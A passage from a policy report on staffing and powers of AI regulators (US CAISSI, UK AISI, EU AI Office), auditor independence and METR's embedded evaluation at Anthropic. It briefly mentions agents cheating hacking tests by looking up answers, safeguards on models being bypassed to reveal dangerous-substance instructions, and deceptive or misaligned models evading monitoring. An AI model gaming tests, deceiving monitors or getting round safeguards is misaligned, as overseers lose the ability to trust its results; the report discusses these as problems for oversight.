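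An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because the clause lapses unless they renew it. But it could lapse just because they are busy or fighting about something else. Expiry also helps companies that oppose the duty, since they only have to delay a vote. A drafter can reduce this risk by letting only the numerical threshold expire and stating what replaces it, as SB 1047 did.

A presumption that a company can rebut, like the one in clause (c), makes a rough rule less unfair in unusual cases. It also puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the weights and the test results. That is reasonable for Larkmoor but harder on a three-person start-up whose tiny model, trained mainly on L-3's answers, sorts invoices into folders. The start-up would have to pay for a hacking test to rebut a presumption that is obviously wrong in its case. A large developer could test its model half-heartedly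 and submit the low score. The law should therefore let the Office repeat the test, and perhaps exempt very small models from the presumption.

*Legal Considerations* also describes a definition that would largely update itself. American chemicals law requires a licence to manufacture any substance not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of known chemicals. A frontier law could likewise cover only models whose abilities regulators don't yet understand, and a model would leave the category as regulators became familiar with it. This fits the ordinary meaning of "frontier" well. But somebody would have to decide when regulators understand a model well enough, which is much harder than checking whether a chemical is on a list.

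### What *Loper Bright* means for delegation

For 40 years before *Loper Bright*, federal courts followed *Chevron* deference. If a statute was ambiguous and an agency's reading of it was reasonable, the court had to accept that reading, even if the judge preferred another. Congress could therefore leave a technical term vague and expect the agency's engineers to define it. Since the 2024 decision, courts adopt an agency's reading only if they find it persuasive.

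*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. A statute let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but didn't make clear how powerful a small motor could be. In 2010 the department included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower wasn't small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule. Today a judge would choose the better of the two readings. A judge could do the same with "released" or "substantially modified" in an AI law.

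*Legal Considerations* explains that an agency can still define a term when Congress explicitly tells it to, so Cavello and colleagues go too far in concluding that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies. It has become risky to rely on an *implied* power, such as the one the Department of Energy might have claimed from its authority to set standards. An agency that expects to lose in court may also regulate more cautiously than Congress intended.

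An explicit power can still be too narrow. If the senator's bill lets the Office change only the number of operations, the Office can't switch to another measure when compute stops being a good guide to ability, and the law could become outdated, as the supercomputer controls did. If the power is too broad, a company can argue that Congress has given away its power to make law. That argument rarely succeeds now, because a statute needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground just twice, both times in 1935, but some justices want a stricter rule. Under a separate doctrine that the Court first named in 2022, agencies also need clear authorisation from Congress for rules of great economic and political importance.

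The staff can deal with most of this in one more paragraph:

> (d) The Office may by rule change the number in (b), or replace it with another measure of a model's abilities, so that the definition covers models able to break into or seriously damage other people's computer systems. Until such a rule takes effect, the number in (b) applies.

This gives the Office an explicit power, a purpose to guide it and a choice of measures, and it keeps the old threshold in force during any delay. The threshold can go down as well as up. A company could still sue, arguing that a new measure doesn't serve the stated purpose, and the Office would need people who could explain to a judge why it does.

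## Staffing the agencies that write and enforce the detailed rules

The Office in the senator's bill can replace an outdated threshold only if it employs people who understand what the threshold measures. Narayan (2026), the UK's AI minister, makes this point in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* with the example of Britain's early laws to protect children working in mills. These laws achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan called this insufficient but said it established the need for institutions with the expertise to act.

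### What technical staff do once a law is in force

The Office's work would begin before Larkmoor filed anything. Clause (a) of the bill requires a new report when a company gives a model "new tools or permissions". Larkmoor might not know whether this covers letting Lark Desk delete entries from a calendar it can already read. The Office's engineers would know that deleting is a separate permission with different risks, and could use it as an example in published guidance.

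Next they would read the reports. Suppose Larkmoor states that L-3 succeeded in only 2% of its attempts to break into a test computer. A specialist would ask which checkpoint the company tested, whether its filters were on, what tools the model had and how many attempts an attacker could make. If attempts are independent and each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A reader without training in statistics could easily find the 2% reassuring.

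The staff would also run their own tests. They would connect the model to tools on isolated computers, set it tasks and read the logs, because a score alone can mislead. For example, an agent may pass a hacking test by finding the answer online, and the US government's testing centre has published research on this kind of cheating. After an incident, the staff would need to find out which weights were running and what the software could access, and secure the logs before the company deleted them. If the Office took the company to court, they would have to explain their findings to a judge.

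Reviewing developers' reports and testing their models could take about 20 people. Suppose ten developers each file four reports a year, and two specialists spend three weeks on each report. That is 240 weeks of work, enough for five or six people. Testing 20 models a year, with five people spending six weeks on each, would take about 14 more. None of them would have time to write guidance or investigate an incident.

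### Three agencies compared

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have a government body that tests or supervises frontier models, but only the European Union's can force a developer to cooperate.

| | US centre | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Small, with an acting director | About 200, over 100 of them technical | More than 125 in 2025, across all its tasks |
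| Budget | $10 million to $15 million a year, depending on the source | About $80 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | Reportedly €46.5 million when it opened in 2024 |
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict sales and impose fines |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary, often before release | Can demand access in some circumstances |
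| Technical pay | Tied to the federal scale | £85,000 to £145,000 in a recent advert | Ordinary EU pay scales |

### The American centre

The US body opened under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and has since replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence", making it CAISSI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center develops voluntary standards with industry and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. This duty can conflict with its testing, because a report that an American model is dangerous could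 help a foreign government justify such regulation.

The centre tests only what companies agree to show it. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Official and outside figures for the centre's budget differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11 million and lists a request for $28 million for the 2027 financial year. The think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million and argues that this is too little for the tasks the administration has given the centre. The figures may count different sources of money, but even the highest is small. The president's science adviser,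 Michael Kratsios, told Representative Obernolte in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

The centre also has problems that more money would not fix. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also does the job. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had ordered the centre to stop publishing its test results. The centre's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so any such order did not end all publication immediately. According to ABC News, the centre had stopped publishing its research by November.

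The White House has meanwhile taken more control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff recently had to start reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be changed or suppressed to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and funding. Both could happen, and even if the centre's results are right, outsiders can't check them when they go first to a political office.

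The White House has also kept its testing methods private. In August it took OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others through a framework for evaluating models but would not publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). There can be good reasons to keep a hacking test secret, but here the companies being tested had seen the framework and independent scientists had not.

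### The proposal for $100 million a year

Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act would establish the centre in statute and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Trahan's office, describes this as an order of magnitude above the current $15 million, though it is less than seven times as much. The centre could also charge fees to large developers and to the private organisations that audit them.

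An authorisation only permits spending. Congress would have to provide the money in a separate appropriations law each year, and it often provides less than the authorised amount. Fees are steadier, but they make an agency partly dependent on the companies it supervises. If five developers pay equal fees, losing one costs the agency a fifth of this income. Setting a levy in law in advance would reduce the companies' influence over the agency.

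The draft would also let the centre pay critical technical experts above the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal office workers, which is capped at just under $200,000 a year. Leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times that, much of it in shares. Higher pay would narrow the gap but not close it, and it would not help a director who expects to be fired within a week. A statute could protect the director with a fixed term and limited grounds for dismissal, although the Supreme Court has become sceptical of such limits.

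### How the UK institute gets around civil service rules

The UK's AI Security Institute has had more success in recruiting, partly thanks to two separate exceptions from normal government practice.

Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* page advertised an AISI job at between £85,000 and £145,000, outside the pay framework for the government's digital staff. AISI reaches these figures by adding a "technical talent allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary. At the top level, the salary is £68,770 and the allowance is £76,230, so the allowance makes up more than half of the package. AISI's *Careers* page explains that staff can spend the allowance however they like, but that the employer's pension contribution of nearly 29% applies only to base salary.

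The other exception concerns hiring. British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition, which can't match the speed of AI companies, where a candidate often goes from application to first day in about a week. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, let the institute fill a small number of posts, within agreed limits, without a full competition for each. Candidates still faced several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results before it raised the number of posts, and it publishes the more senior appointments. A legislature could copy almost all of this, since it speeds up hiring but still leaves a record of who got a job and how.

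The exceptions don't apply to everyone. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology advertised for someone to lead the institute's work on pay and reward at a salary of £44,620. Security vetting also limits the choice of staff. The institute can hire technical experts of almost any nationality, but the highest clearance usually requires at least ten years of recent UK residence.

AISI has about 200 staff, according to one of its job adverts. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced a further £120 million for the institute.

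The institute lacks legal power, so it can only advise companies to fix the faults it finds. In an exchange published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that could reveal instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic went ahead with the release anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models. The peer's question doesn't establish whether Anthropic fixed the faults before the release.

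A company can also refuse to take part. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The government is considering rules for reporting serious incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but these are not yet law. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked the institute for a meeting in July and did not get a reply until September.

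One well-staffed institute does not give other regulators the same skills. The Royal Statistical Society told the AI minister that the UK's regulatory framework had developed faster than the ability to evaluate AI systems. Officials who supervise medical devices or banks may also need to test agents, and the AI Security Institute can't do all of that testing for them.

### The EU AI Office and its scientific panel

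The EU AI Office has powers that the other two lack. Under the AI Act, it can require a developer to supply documents. If the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through the developer's interface or other technical means, including access to source code. The Commission can then restrict or recall the model and impose fines. These enforcement powers have applied to general-purpose models since August 2026.

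Comparing the office's staff of more than 125 with the UK's 200 overstates the office's capacity, because many of its staff work on research funding, innovation or the rest of the Act. It hires many specialists as contract staff on ordinary EU pay scales, and they must normally be EU citizens. The office has strong powers, but it recruits from a smaller pool than the British institute and can't offer a similar allowance.

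The scientific panel partly makes up for this. The Commission appoints up to 60 experts to it for renewable two-year terms, and they must be independent of AI developers and publish their interests. The panel advises on tests and on which models pose systemic risks, and can send the office a formal "qualified alert" about a dangerous one. The office can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. But panel members have other jobs, and the office still needs officials with time to investigate alerts.

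### State enforcers

American states have spread the work across existing bodies. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports, and the state's attorney general can sue. Neither was set up to examine AI models. An emergency office can respond to disasters, but it may have nobody who can tell whether a developer's summary of risks from internal use of its models leaves something out.

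New York's amended RAISE Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will oversee large developers and publish annual reports, while the attorney general will bring cases. This is close to the supervision Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, because the department already has experience inspecting companies continuously and handling their confidential records. It will still have to compete with the federal government and AI developers to hire people who understand model training.

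In Illinois, too, the attorney general enforces the frontier law, SB 315. The draft federal act would turn the three states' laws into national standards. State attorneys general could still enforce them and could choose to receive the companies' confidential reports. This protects against a federal agency that does nothing. But 50 states can't each build a testing laboratory, so most would depend on the federal centre's technical findings, which are of little use to them if the centre keeps them private.

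### How scientists wrote the EU's code of practice

The EU's code for general-purpose models is the largest attempt so far to have outside scientists write detailed AI rules. The AI Office invited applications in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. It chose 13 independent experts from the applicants to lead four working groups as chairs and vice-chairs. The office selected them for their expertise, also considered gender and geography, and required them to have no financial interest in the developers. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on technical measures against risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who led the group on governance.

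The chairs, rather than the companies or the Commission, drafted the code. They published a first draft on 14 November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. Participants had two to four weeks to comment on each, and the chairs met developers in separate workshops. The final code came out on 10 July, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties it explained took effect.

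The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; manipulation; large-scale discrimination; and the use of models to automate AI research. The third draft required every developer to assess only the first four. It moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could consider, and no longer treated automated research as a separate category.

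The final code also contains detail that legislators rarely get right on their own. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day rule covers a kind of incident that the Act's definition may miss, as the break-in at Hugging Face later showed. But only companies that sign the code commit to these deadlines.

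In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, blamed industry for the changes and complained that developers had privileged access through their own workshops. Other participants had to compete for attention in large online meetings, where they voted on which questions the chairs would answer. The two groups also pointed out that consultancies helping the Commission run the process had business ties to large technology companies. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights voluntary.

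The access was unequal, but it isn't clear how much that changed the text. Developers know what a test costs and whether it is possible, so a chair who never spoke to them separately might write rules that nobody could follow. The chairs may also have narrowed the list because discrimination usually arises from how a deployer uses a model, which a developer can't easily test. The largest companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went far beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code.

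A legislature that copied this process could make such disputes easier to settle without excluding the companies. It could publish a record of every meeting with a developer and require the chairs to explain each major change and name the comments that persuaded them. It could also give critics of the industry their own workshops of the same length.

### Staff on loan

An agency that can't hire enough experts can borrow them through *secondments*, in which an employer lends someone to the agency for a fixed period and often keeps paying some or all of their salary. The UK institute takes secondees as well as permanent staff and consultants. Secondments are quick and cheap, but they raise the same worry about funders as the congressional fellowships. The worry is more serious at a regulator, because a secondee may see secrets belonging to their employer's rivals or help decide whether to investigate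 the employer paying their salary.

According to Representative Lori Trahan's office, the Great American AI Act would require temporary fellows, contractors and consultants to certify, before doing AI work for a federal agency, that they would not perform "inherently governmental functions". The head of the agency would have to certify this too. These functions are decisions that only officials may make, such as issuing a binding rule or bringing a case. The certification would keep a borrowed engineer from signing an order against Larkmoor, but not from writing the technical memo that determines what the order contains. If an official signs the memo without understanding it, the engineer has in effect made the decision.

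Governments can also accept resources from AI companies. The Treasury's plans for a new AI Biosecurity Lab include up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is separate from the AI Security Institute and doesn't regulate either company. But the same government will decide whether to regulate them, and ministers may find it harder to be strict with companies whose donated credits keep a public laboratory running.

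### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for frontier models. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

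The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December the companies have to set up the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

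The company chooses and presumably pays its auditor, which reports to the board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, and the administration hasn't said how it will check compliance. An audit could still be useful, because a director who learns that the company's monitoring doesn't work can demand repairs, and may fear a lawsuit for ignoring the warning. But a regulator might never see the report, and the public might learn only that an audit took place.

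The timetable also requires the auditor to be in place a month before the minimum standards for controls, so for the first few weeks there may be no agreed standards to audit against. If so, each company sets its own, and an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company meets standards that are far too low.

The Great American AI Act would make this much stricter. Large developers would have to hire a private organisation licensed by the federal centre, give it enough access and let it report its audits to the centre. The centre could revoke a licence if the auditor lost its independence or used outdated methods. Trahan's office argues that private organisations can adapt faster than a federal regulator.

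That may be true of the testing, but the draft would also have these organisations assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophe. A private company would then decide how much risk the public should accept from the customer who pays its fees. The draft also protects auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they audited, which removes one reason to be careful. It would be better for the auditor to measure the risk and for an official to decide, under a standard in the statute, whether it is acceptable.

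### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can insist on narrow redactions. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits.

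The arrangement has already produced findings that an outsider could not have reached. METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) was low. It agreed, but examples missing from the public version led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a regulator who read only that version would have rated the monitoring too highly.

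In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers speed up, is plausible. But readers can't check METR's reasoning without that evidence, so they have to trust it. A government official with the right to read the full version could check the reasoning without revealing the details to competitors.

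METR's staff at Anthropic are only partly comparable to bank examiners. Examiners work for the government, and a bank can't send them away. METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them, and they can't issue orders.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can redact or withhold | What the regulator must still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondee | The agency, the employer or both | The agency | Whether the advice favours the employer |
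| Auditor under the accord | The audited company | The company, since the accord doesn't require publication | Whether the standards and the audit were good enough |
| Licensed auditor in the draft act | The developer | The developer can redact its public reports, but the centre gets the audits | Whether the auditor deserves its licence and the developer broke the law |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's own funders, with some free access from developers | Anthropic, within narrow limits | Whether the risk is acceptable and what to order |

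### Conflicts of interest and the shortage of experts

The simplest rule would bar anyone with recent ties to an AI company from regulating one, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how to train, test or contain a frontier model. The EU's code allows for a shortage of such experts. Developers generally need independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, but a company is exempt if it searched early and properly and failed to find a qualified one.

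People also move from government to industry. A letter on the UK Parliament website raises concern that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, has taken a global lobbying role. An official who hopes for such a job may treat a potential employer leniently without breaking any rules.

The best evidence on how to manage these conflicts comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the real figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later added bonuses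 for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

The Gujarat experiment changed several things together, so it can't show which mattered most. AI audits are also harder to check than emissions readings, which a second inspector can repeat, because two honest experts may disagree about whether a company's monitoring would catch a deceptive model. But auditors face the same temptation in both fields, and the Gujarat scheme did not require its auditors to have no connection to industry.

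For frontier AI, the regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on all large developers. It could also repeat a random sample of their tests. If the approved list were very short, an auditor might examine the same company year after year, so the law should limit each auditor to perhaps three consecutive audits of the same company.

A separate rule should let the company ask to redact details from the public version of an audit but require it to give the regulator the full text and a reason for every redaction. An official without a stake in the result would settle disputes. The public version should state how much of the evidence is missing, as METR's November assessment did.

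Experts should disclose their employers, funders and shareholdings, and sell any shares in the companies they oversee. A former Larkmoor engineer could stay away from Larkmoor's cases for two years. That doesn't make her neutral about its rivals, so she should work on their cases with someone who has different ties. Departing officials could face a similar wait before lobbying former colleagues, though a long ban would deter the people the agency most needs unless it paid them for that time.

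These safeguards all depend on a permanent staff that can recognise a bad audit. An agency of 20 could borrow specialists for a rare biological test, but it needs its own people to choose the tests, read the full reports and decide when to go to court. If its staff can't repeat an auditor's calculation, the power to revoke the auditor's licence will be of little use.
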